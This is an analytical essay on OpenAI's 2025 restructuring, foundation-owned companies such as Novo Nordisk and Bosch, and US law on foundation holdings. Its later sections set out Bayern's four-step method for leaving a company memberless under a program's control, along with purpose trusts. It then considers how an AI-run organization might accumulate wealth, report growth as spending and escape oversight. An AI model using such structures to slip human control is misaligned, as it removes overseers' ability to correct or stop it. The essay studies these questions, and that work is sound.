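In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then it had already changed its plan, announcing on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company but that the profit caps would be removed.

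### The settlement with Delaware and California

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. She hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). On October 28, 2025, she announced that she would not object. Bonta had reached a similar agreement the day before.

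The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through Class N shares, which only it holds. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create new shares that vote on directors. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of an AI model.

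The agreement has some gaps:

- The foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. It must give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, but the agreement gives him no veto, so he might have to go to court to stop it.
- Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain.
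- Outside safety and security, the company's directors may balance the mission against profit.

Nearly the same people run OpenAI's foundation and its company. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight foundation directors, and all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also joined the company's board. The settlement required a second director to serve only on the foundation's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That claim was too strong by 2026, when Kolter testified that his committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the foundation can still be a weak negotiator over money even if the safety committee is independent on model releases.

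### The dispute over 26 percent

At the time of the deal, the company was worth about $500 billion. The foundation received 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

The critics mainly argue that the nonprofit already owned most of what OpenAI might one day earn. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which points out that OpenAI's own president had said "all but a fraction" of the money would go back to the world because of the profit caps. Thezvi agrees that most of the money OpenAI might make lies beyond $1 trillion in profits, though he calls one projection of a $30.9 trillion valuation "deeply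 silly".

The terms of the caps are not public, so the following figures are invented. In this example, which leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit was entitled to 2 percent of the first $1 trillion in profits and all profits above that.

| Total profits eventually paid out ($ billion) | Nonprofit's share under the caps ($ billion) | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 130 |
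| 1,000 | 20 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 4,020 | 1,300 |

The foundation is better off with 26 percent than with the caps unless profits exceed about $1.3 trillion. Suppose total profits could only be $500 billion or $5 trillion. The two arrangements would be worth the same on average if the larger total had about a 4 percent chance, and the caps would be worth more if its chance were higher. People who agreed on every legal question could still disagree about the price if they disagreed about how likely an AI company was to earn trillions.

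The nonprofit gave up more than its old right to profits. Transformer's earlier analysis, *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, reported that Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, thought the nonprofit was probably entitled to at most half of future profits. At OpenAI's valuation at the time, that share would have been worth at most $78.5 billion, not counting the value of the nonprofit's control of the company. The final stake was worth more in dollars, but only because OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled.

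OpenAI replies that the foundation now owns ordinary shares, which rise with the company's value, and that the shares and the warrant together leave it "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of OpenAI's success. The board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. The foundation can also sell its shares and spend the money now, which it could not do with its earlier right to distant profits above a cap.

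The unanimous vote is weak evidence of a fair price because most of the directors were also going to run the company. Moelis's work for Delaware is better evidence, but Jennings's announcement contains no valuation. Bonta agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's information and its representation that the terms were fair to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant could give the foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution when its committee reviews a new model.

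### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a founder and early donor, had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. After the settlement, his lawyer said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" what OpenAI had done (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). Musk was seeking $150 billion (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

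On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had brought his charitable-trust and unjust-enrichment claims too late, and the judge adopted its verdict two days later. As Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains, the jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The tithe-payers who sued over Ensign Peak also lost their last case because they had sued too late. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims continued, and the judge appointed a mediator in July. By that autumn Musk had not been able to appeal.

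### The position at the end of 2026

A tax filing that became public in December 2026 was the OpenAI foundation's first since the restructuring. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and rights to a further $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. That made it the country's largest charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

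The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, though it held the shares for only the last two months of that year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, reports that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, without setting a date; at $1 billion a year, that would take 25 years.

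The 5 percent rule does not apply to the foundation because it is not a private foundation in tax law. If it did, the foundation would have to distribute about $8.4 billion a year, based on the value of its assets at the end of 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) criticizes the foundation's slow start, particularly because OpenAI's chief executive expects AGI soon. In September 2026 the foundation still had no chief executive and no known staff for overseeing the company. It also had not named the second director who would serve only on its own board, which it had to do by late October.

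Bracy (2026) reports in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that Bonta's office confirmed a continuing investigation of OpenAI in reply to a public records request.

A new foundation needs time to hire people who can judge grants, and this foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, whose shares have no public market. OpenAI delayed its stock market listing, and its president expects the company to be ready in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). It was also discussing a funding round that could value it above $1.4 trillion (TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026)). At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the foundation's shares would be worth $280 billion to $350 billion if it owned between a fifth and a quarter of the company.

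Many foundations that control a company refuse to sell shares because they would lose control. As Bracy points out, the OpenAI Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors through its Class N stock. Selling will be much easier after a listing, but a large sale could depress the share price of a company that most of the foundation's directors also run.

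## Companies owned by foundations

Foundations in northern Europe have controlled large companies for generations, and many of these companies do as well as their competitors. They are the hardest case for the view that only an owner's interest in profit keeps an organization efficient. The controlling shareholder is a foundation, which has no owners, so nobody in control gets richer when profits rise. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, reported that such foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations.

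A founder typically sets up the foundation by giving it shares, and under Danish law the founder can't take them back. The foundation's purposes under its charter are usually to look after the company and to support charity. The foundation's directors mostly choose their own successors and receive fixed fees, which averaged about $13,000 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's data. Danish law sets no minimum payout, so the foundation can put everything it earns back into business.

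### Votes and money at Novo Nordisk and Bosch

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation owns a holding company, Novo Holdings, which owns Novo Nordisk's A shares. Each A share has ten times as many votes as a B share, and the A shares don't trade on the stock market. According to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, the foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares.

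If Novo Nordisk had only 100 shares, about 24 would be A shares with ten votes each and 76 would be B shares with one vote each, for a total of 316 votes. Novo Holdings would own all the A shares and four B shares, giving it 244 votes, or 77 percent. If the company paid a dividend of 100 kroner, Novo Holdings would receive only 28 and the other shareholders 72. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position, since it appoints OpenAI's directors while owning about a quarter of the shares.

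The German engineering company Bosch, which has no publicly traded shares, separates voting rights from ownership of capital almost completely. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, owns nearly all the capital and is funded by the dividends. It transferred its voting rights to a trust, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, whose task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and financial independence. The figures come from Novo Holdings' *Fact sheet*, Bosch (2026) and earlier statements by Bosch and the Stiftung.

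| Company | Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Holdings | 28.1% | 77.3% |
| Novo Nordisk | Other shareholders | 71.9% | 22.7% |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Stiftung | About 94% | None |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | 0.01% | About 93% |
| Bosch | Founder's descendants | 0.001% | About 7% |
| Bosch | A nonprofit the descendants set up, and Bosch itself | About 6% | None |

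Novo Nordisk has ordinary residual claimants who hold most of the capital but cannot outvote the foundation. At Bosch, almost all the profit belongs to charities.

### How the companies perform

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), he found that they did slightly better than others among the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. Later studies covered more firms and more countries. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 others. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industries, 296 firms in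 all.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets, listed firms worldwide, 2001–2020 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Tobin's q, same firms | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Equity as a share of assets, Danish firms, 2003–2012 | 52% | 42% |
| Danish firms that closed, merged or were taken over | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Tobin's q is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by its assets, so a higher figure means investors value the business more relative to its assets. Schröder and Thomsen estimate that foundation-owned firms have a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than other firms, after adjusting for size, debt, age and other factors. Share prices also reacted better to acquisitions announced by foundation-owned firms than to those announced by others, although Jensen expected managers with spare cash to waste it on acquisitions. Earlier studies found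 that foundation-owned firms grew about as fast as others and that their growth varied less from year to year.

The survival figures are harder to interpret because foundation-owned Danish firms had 817 employees on average, against 38 at the others, and large firms close less often. The foundation-owned firms still survived better than firms of similar size, but not better than family firms. They also borrow less, which in itself helps a firm to survive.

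Some results are less favourable. Draheim and Franke (2017) found that German foundation-owned firms employed more people than matched firms for the amount of business they did, and performed slightly worse financially. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Carlsberg Foundation and other foundations that control companies helped fund Schröder and Thomsen's study.

### Founders give away good companies

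Foundation-owned firms may do well because they were already successful when their founders donated them, since a founder with a failing company has little to give. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for an average of 44 years, longer than any founder could foresee, and that unusually high profits normally fade within about five years. They found no sustained decline in the firms' performance.

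This shows that the advantage lasts, but not that foundations cause it. The advantage could instead come from a famous brand or a strong research department, which can also last for decades, and companies that fail or leave their foundations may drop out of the comparison. Until 1987, some Danish founders also had a tax motive, since giving their shares to a foundation let them avoid inheritance tax, but this mattered only if the company was already valuable enough to produce a large tax bill.

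Schröder and Thomsen also looked at the 2008 financial crisis. The market value of foundation-owned firms held up better than that of matched firms, and they seem to have cut fewer jobs, though the result for jobs is weak. Because no founder had planned for the crisis, this is better evidence that ownership matters, at least in a crisis, but the foundation-owned firms' low debt could explain much of the difference. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive, not that it is superior.

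### Managerial distance

Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of the selection problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other. At one extreme, the same people sit on both boards and meet in the same office, so the foundation's directors have to judge their own work. At the other, the foundation's directors see the company much as an outside investor would. Hansmann and Thomsen called this separation managerial distance and gave one point for each of six features:

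- The two boards have no more than two directors in common.
- Other people own some of the company's shares.
- The shares trade on a stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter gives it a general charitable purpose.

One study scored 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 on how separate they were from the foundations that owned them. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1 percentage point higher, compared with an average return of 5.1 percent. For a company with the sample average of 3 billion kroner in assets, that is about 30 million kroner a year. Separate boards mattered most, followed by outside shareholders. A little overlap between the boards seemed to help, since the most profitable companies shared one or two directors with their foundation.

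A profitable company could more easily afford a separate foundation office or a stock market listing, so profit might lead to distance rather than result from it. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen scored 84 of the companies on their distance in 1998. These scores predicted profits five to ten years later, but profits in 1998 did not predict later scores. That is reasonable evidence that distance came first, though a single year's profit is a noisy measure.

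Distant foundations were also more willing to change managers. Each extra point on the score nearly doubled the odds that a company replaced its chief executive in a given year, and made poor profits more likely to lead to a replacement. Where the score was zero, poor profits had no clear effect on replacement. Thomsen and colleagues found that managers leave foundation-owned firms less often than other firms, which they regard as a sign of patience. At a foundation run by the company's own directors, it could equally mean that the directors are unwilling to dismiss a friend.

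When Hansmann and Thomsen excluded companies with outside shareholders, the effect of distance became small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The outside shareholders, who are residual claimants, may therefore account for much of the benefit. By contrast, Schröder and Thomsen found that the return on assets of unlisted foundation-owned firms was about 3.4 percentage points higher than that of similar listed ones. But an unlisted firm may still have outside shareholders, so neither study shows how well a company performs when nobody has a personal stake in it.

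### Which disciplines remain

Competition is probably the most dependable check on foundation-owned companies. Those in Denmark sell beer, hearing aids and container shipping, often abroad, to customers who can easily go elsewhere. Hospitals and universities rarely face such direct competition. If a company is listed, its share price also gives a public measure of its performance, and minority shareholders can complain or sell.

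The foundation also needs dividends to make grants. Hansmann and Thomsen expected a general charitable purpose to make directors care more about profit, but it had the least effect of the six features. Schröder and Thomsen, however, found higher profit margins at firms owned by charitable foundations than at firms whose foundations also support the founder's family.

Public oversight of Danish foundations is light. Two government offices check that foundations obey the law and their charters, and occasionally reduce directors' fees. The offices can replace a board only for gross violations, which do not include poor management, and private parties generally can't sue. Nobody can buy control of a company against its foundation's wishes, and the foundation's directors have no shares or bonuses to lose. Lenders also have less influence, because these companies borrow little.

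Some foundation-owned Danish banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks. The law had required most of a bank foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well, until parliament changed this in 2011. The failures show that the average results for foundation-owned companies are not a guarantee for any one company.

### The foundation replaces Novo Nordisk's board

In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing share of the American weight-loss drug market to Eli Lilly and to sellers of cheaper copies. The company replaced its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation then installed a new board. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, criticized the old board for reacting too slowly and became chair of the company as well. The American pension fund CalSTRS voted against the new board on November 14, and Norway's state investment fund abstained,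 according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. The foundation did not need their support because it held 77 percent of the votes.

A foundation with no owners can clearly act forcefully as an owner itself, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation had good reason to. Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd* attributes the fall in Novo Holdings' assets to Novo Nordisk's share price. But the other shareholders, who held almost three quarters of the capital, could not have replaced the board if the foundation had been content with it.

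Norway's fund abstained again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping, 2026, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). Sørensen is supposed to hold both posts for two to three years. Sharing one director with the company would not lower the foundation's managerial distance score, because the index allows two, but Sørensen now has to judge a company whose board he leads. For the March meeting, the company nominated two experienced drug executives to the board, including the head of the Danish company Genmab.

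It is too early to say whether the change at Novo Nordisk worked. The company's shares fell 49 percent in the year to February 2026, according to insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας*. It was first to market with a weight-loss pill of its kind, but its next injection failed to beat Eli Lilly's drug in a trial.

Novo Nordisk's former chief executive soon found another senior role in Denmark, as chair of the drug company Lundbeck, which announced his appointment in October 2026 (Jæger, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*, 2026). A month later, the Lundbeck Foundation, which has a large stake in Lundbeck, hired Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief as its director (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that Denmark's business community might be small enough for reputation to motivate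 executives in part, as pay does elsewhere. But in such a small community, losing a top job may not hurt an executive much.

### Whether the foundations accumulate

The equity figures show that foundation-owned companies keep more of their own capital, but the companies don't seem to hoard cash. Schröder and Thomsen found that the listed ones paid out a larger share of their profits as dividends than comparable firms did. This leaves open what the foundations do with the dividends.

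Novo Holdings has 238 billion kroner invested outside Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis. According to its *Annual Results 2025*, it received 15.4 billion kroner from those two companies in 2025 and had a return of 9.2 percent before currency changes. If that return applies to the outside investments, they earned roughly another 20 billion, and the foundation would have had to give away about 35 billion that year to keep its wealth outside the two companies from growing. One of its larger commitments, to an institute that supports start-ups, is worth up to 5.5 billion over ten years.

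A foundation that depends on one drug company has a good reason to hold other investments, as the fall in Novo Nordisk's shares showed. But the 238 billion kroner also resembles a university's quasi-endowment.

At Bosch the wealth builds up inside the company. Bosch reports 195 million euros in funding for 2025, presumably what its charity, the Stiftung, spent. That would satisfy the American 5 percent rule for a foundation worth 3.9 billion euros, but a company with annual sales of about 90 billion euros is probably worth several times as much. The Stiftung would spend a larger dividend but has no vote on it. The votes belong to a trust that must protect the company's financial independence, which favours keeping profits in the business.

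### The American limit and its exception

Few American founders can copy these arrangements. Since 1969, a private foundation and its insiders, such as the donor's family, have generally been allowed to own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares combined. If the family keeps 15 percent, the foundation can hold 5. The limit rises to 35 percent if unrelated people control the company, according to OpenJurist's *26 USC 4943*. The law firm Seyfarth explains that the rule is meant to stop people from using a foundation to keep control of a business.

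A foundation that holds more than the limit owes a tax of 10 percent of the value of the excess, and another 200 percent if it still doesn't sell. A foundation $50 million over the limit would owe $5 million and then $100 million. Congress gave foundations that already had larger stakes in 1969 at least ten years to sell them. The limit, like the 5 percent rule, does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation.

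In February 2018 Congress made an exception, known as the Newman's Own exception after the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A foundation may now own all of a company indefinitely under certain conditions. The foundation must not have bought the shares, and each year the company must pay it all net operating income left after taxes and a reasonable reserve. The donor's family may not work for the company or owe it money. The company's directors and officers and the donor's family must together make up less than half of the foundation's board.

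The last condition resembles the board separation that Hansmann and Thomsen found most useful. The payment rule limits accumulation inside the company more tightly than Danish law does. Adler & Colvin's *Excess Business Holdings and 4943g*, a law firm's guide, says most family foundations would have to change their governance significantly to qualify, because the donor's children often run both the foundation and the business.

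## Memberless companies and purpose trusts as holders of AI-controlled wealth

A foundation that controls a company has no owners, but its human directors still decide how to vote the company's shares. American company law may allow an organization to operate without human directors too. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) proposed a company with no owners that acts on a computer program's decisions. He developed the method a year later in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*. In one of his examples, the program would run a vending-machine business, paying people to install and stock the machines and checking that they had done the work.

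A program can't own a vending machine because the law treats the program itself as property, but a company can own machines, sign contracts and go to court. If the company must do whatever the program decides, the program can use the company's rights without having any of its own.

### How a company loses its last member

Bayern's method relies on the limited liability company, a flexible American business form that has members instead of shareholders. The members set its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. A corporation would be less suitable. LoPucki (2018) points out in *Algorithmic Entities* that a nonprofit corporation can already exist without members, but according to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a corporation's managers must be human beings.

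Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. The founder forms a limited liability company and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as the program decides.
3. She transfers the program's computers, and any intellectual property in it, to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

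Forming the company is now routine, although lawyers once doubted that a company could have a single owner. Courts may refuse to enforce an agreement that is too vague, but Bayern argues that they have enforced far vaguer agreements than the founder's, and that she can make hers as precise as necessary. Transferring property to the company is also ordinary, though oddly the company then owns the program that directs it.

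The founder's withdrawal is the doubtful step, because many states have copied the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But the act lists the dissolution rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and Bayern notes that the 90-day rule is not among them. On his reading, the founder could write 90,000 days into the agreement instead, or about 246 years. Even if the company dissolved, it would continue to exist while it sold its assets and paid its debts. This can take years, and someone who is not a member can manage it.

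State laws vary. The New York figure comes from Bayern (2019), *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, and the Nevada rule from FindLaw's *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.491*.

| Law | What happens when a company has no member |
|---|---|
| Uniform act | It dissolves after 90 days, unless the agreement sets another period |
| New York | It has 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement sets |
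| Minnesota | It dissolves after 90 days, but the count cannot start until a first member has joined |
| Virginia | It can begin without members, and on Bayern's reading has no default deadline for replacing the last one |
| Nevada | If a sole member dies, her heirs may take her place, unless the company's documents provide otherwise |

A founder who withdraws as a member gives up control of the company, but under the uniform act she keeps her right to any money it pays out. To leave the company without a residual claimant, she would have to give up that right as well.

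### Companies that own each other

If a court insisted that every company have a member, the founder could form two companies, make each the sole member of the other, and then withdraw from both. LoPucki doubts Bayern's reading of the rules on memberless companies, but he accepts that this arrangement would work. Corporation statutes generally prevent a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, but limited liability company statutes usually have no such rule.

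Bayern also describes a company whose members have no practical power. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and the agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. She pays 20 of them a little more to promise to vote no. Since 11 refusals block a change, it would still fail if 9 of the 20 broke their promise.

### Whether courts would accept it

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, replied that courts would not read the statutes this way. New York defines a limited liability company (LLC) as an organization of "one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses all its members is no longer an LLC. He also thought courts would reject a company with no human in control as an absurd result that legislators never intended.

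Bayern answers that the New York definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for companies that temporarily have no members. The uniform act goes further and lets people form a company before it has any members. Bayern also doubts that the absurdity would be obvious by the time a case reached court. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. They have lost nothing they could sue over, and undoing the sale would be unfair to someone.

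Bayern has the better argument about the wording. However, legislators mostly had in mind "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a customer needs one. A judge could accept those and still refuse to recognize a company that its founder meant to leave without members forever. The challenge may also come from the founder's heirs, who have a better case than the neighbours. If the company became rich, they would have a strong reason to argue that her withdrawal was invalid and that they had inherited her membership.

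### Competition between jurisdictions

Bayern says that legislatures could easily close the gap if they disliked the result. LoPucki thinks they could not, because governments compete to sell company charters. A founder can form a company in any state or country and do business almost anywhere, and the law of the place where she formed it still governs its internal affairs. If California banned companies under a program's control, a founder in Los Angeles could form hers in another state and run it from Los Angeles. In 2005 Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from selling charters, and a state in that position would be reluctant to offer founders less than its rivals do.

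Officials would also struggle to find these companies. Researchers led by J. C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries that form companies for customers. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification. LoPucki cited an estimate that a bill to make American companies disclose their real owners had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

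His argument better explains why the gap might stay open than why many people would use it. The founder must pay for the company and then give up control of it. LoPucki expects criminals to be the most eager users, since nobody can imprison a program, but he also suggests that a donor might trust a program to follow her instructions more than she would trust a charity's board. The Robertsons, who accused Princeton of misusing their family's gift, might have found that appealing. Bayern gives the example of a company that awards grants to anyone who produces a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

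### Purpose trusts

A founder could also put the money in a trust. In an ordinary trust, a trustee owns property and must use it for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can sue if she doesn't. For a charitable trust, the attorney general can sue instead. A purpose trust serves a private purpose, such as looking after a grave or keeping a program running, and has no beneficiaries.

English judges have objected to purpose trusts since the early nineteenth century, because a court cannot enforce a trustee's duties if nobody has the right to bring a claim. They tolerated a few, mainly for graves and animals, in which the trustee was free to carry out the founder's wishes but could not be forced to.

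Modern statutes address a purpose trust's lack of beneficiaries by giving someone else the right to enforce it. Under the Uniform Trust Code, which most American states have adopted in some form, the founder can name that person, and if she doesn't, a court can. The code suggests a limit of 21 years, but Delaware and South Dakota allow purpose trusts that last forever.

The code also has an unusual rule that if a court finds that a trust holds more than its purpose requires, the surplus goes to the founder or her heirs, unless the trust's terms send it elsewhere. Suppose a founder leaves $10 million to keep a public database online for 21 years at a cost of $200,000 a year. If the money earns 3 percent after inflation, the trust needs only about $3.1 million, so her heirs could ask the court for the other $6.9 million. No one would profit in this way from proving that a charity holds too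 much. The founder can remove the heirs' incentive by naming a different recipient, and in a state that allows perpetual trusts, the trustee can argue that the purpose requires a much larger fund. The trust's enforcer would not profit from proving an excess and may be a friend of the founder.

A program cannot be a trustee, because a trustee must be a legal person. The trust's terms could instruct the trustee to follow the program, but she would still be responsible for her actions and would have to refuse an unlawful instruction. The founder could also make the trustee the sole member of a limited liability company that a program runs. The company would then always have a member, so the 90-day rule would not apply. However, the trustee and the enforcer could object to what the program did.

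Companies already use purpose trusts to stay independent. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, gave all the company's voting shares, 2 percent of the total, to a purpose trust. The other 98 percent went to a nonprofit that receives the dividends. As at Bosch, the people who vote do not receive the profits.

The table compares the usual legal position of each form.

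| Form | Who can sue over how it uses its money | Who can end it | Who gets what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| American charity | The attorney general, and only rarely donors or beneficiaries | Its board or a court | Another charity |
| Danish foundation that owns a company | Mainly government offices | Its board, with official approval | Whatever purposes its charter names |
| Purpose trust under the uniform code | The enforcer | A court, or the end of the 21 years | The founder or her heirs, unless the terms name someone else |
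| Memberless company | Probably nobody, though creditors can sue for their debts | The state, for example if it stops filing reports and paying fees | The founder, if she kept her economic right; otherwise unclear |

The memberless company has the fewest people who could object to its saving. It can still lose a lawsuit like any other company, and Bayern notes that a program unable to hire a lawyer would lose by default.

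### The law in 2026

Idaho and Utah have statutes that bar courts and officials from recognizing AI, animals or nature as legal persons (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. One, in Wisconsin, would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other legal right. The essay opposes such bills, partly because legal status could help courts hold advanced systems responsible for harm.

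These laws probably do not affect Bayern's method, because the company is the legal person and the program remains property. A ban would have to restrict who may control a company, and it would have little effect on companies formed in other states.

Other states have accommodated decentralized autonomous organizations, which are groups that pool digital assets and follow rules written into software, usually with members voting on proposals. Wyoming brought these groups under its law on limited liability companies in 2021, and other states soon considered similar bills, according to *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* (2023). Wyoming added a nonprofit version in 2024, which requires at least 100 members. These laws give legal form to groups of people, so they don't provide for a company with no members. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a legal clinic's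 work on whether an AI could manage such an organization or be a member of one. An AI would have difficulty holding a membership as long as it is not a legal person.

Arbel (2026) proposes an "A-corp", which AI systems would run but humans would own. Courts could then trace the systems' actions to an owner, who would also be the residual claimant that Bayern's method can remove.

No court seems to have ruled on a memberless company controlled by a program. Courts in the United States and Britain have refused to recognize an AI system as an inventor, but only in patent cases. The closest ruling on organizations is probably a 2023 judgment against Ooki DAO, whose software ran a trading platform. A federal court in California treated the group as an association that regulators could sue, and ordered it to pay $643,542 after it failed to answer the complaint. Bayern had warned about this kind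 of loss, although human token holders governed Ooki DAO.

There is no well-documented example of a memberless company run by an AI system. Operating agreements are private, so this is weak evidence that none exists. In the known cases of AI systems handling money, people kept control. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose products and set prices, people restocked the shelves, and the shop lost money. Anthropic could have closed it at any time. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, and its holdings later rose into the millions as people sent it cryptocurrencies. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, held the keys to the wallet.

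## What the nonprofit record implies for organizations run by AI

No memberless company run by an AI system is known to exist, so the record of charities and foundations is the nearest evidence on whether one would hoard money. Charities and foundations accumulated wealth where four conditions held: nobody had a claim on the surplus, the people in charge gained from a large reserve, outsiders lacked either information or the right to sue, and nothing forced the organization to spend or distribute the money. Whether an AI-run organization would share these conditions depends mostly on whether it has shareholders.

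| Condition | AI runs a company with shareholders | AI runs an organization without owners |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can claim the surplus | No, the shareholders can | Yes |
| Those in charge gain from a large reserve | Only if the program's instructions reward size | The same, but perhaps nobody can change the instructions |
| Outsiders lack information or standing | Partly, since shareholders can see accounts and sue | Yes, unless the founder names an enforcer |
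| Nothing forces the money out | Partly, since no law requires a dividend but a buyer can take over | Yes, unless a payout rule applies |

Putting a program in charge of a company with shareholders changes little about who can claim its surplus. Shareholders may even find a program easier to replace than a chief executive with friends on the board, but they need enough votes to do it, which Novo Nordisk's outside shareholders lack.

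An AI-run organization without shareholders could face fewer checks than a charity. State attorneys general oversee charities, but a company with no members probably has no equivalent overseer. These checks depend more on an organization's legal form than on whether an AI runs it. For example, a private foundation that follows an AI's advice must still pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year.

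The comparison between nonprofits and organizations run by AI is weakest on who gains from a large reserve. Unlike the managers studied by Galle and by Core and colleagues, an AI program draws no salary and gets no prestige from a large portfolio. But the company that supplies its computing power earns more as the organization grows, much as an adviser who charges a percentage of an endowment earns more as the endowment grows.

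### Growth, speed and the absence of donors

Universities mostly invest their surplus in other people's businesses. An AI-run organization might instead buy more computing power and run more copies of its program. It could record much of this as spending and so report a small reserve while growing quickly.

An organization run by AI might also grow faster than an endowment. If it started with $100 million, earned 8 percent a year and paid nothing out, it would have $147 million after five years. If it earned a hypothetical 30 percent a year by expanding its own business, it would have $371 million. Canada's government must review its payout quota after five years, and a regulator on that timetable would be reviewing an organization almost four times its original size. A program can also move money in seconds, while most charities report to the authorities once a year.

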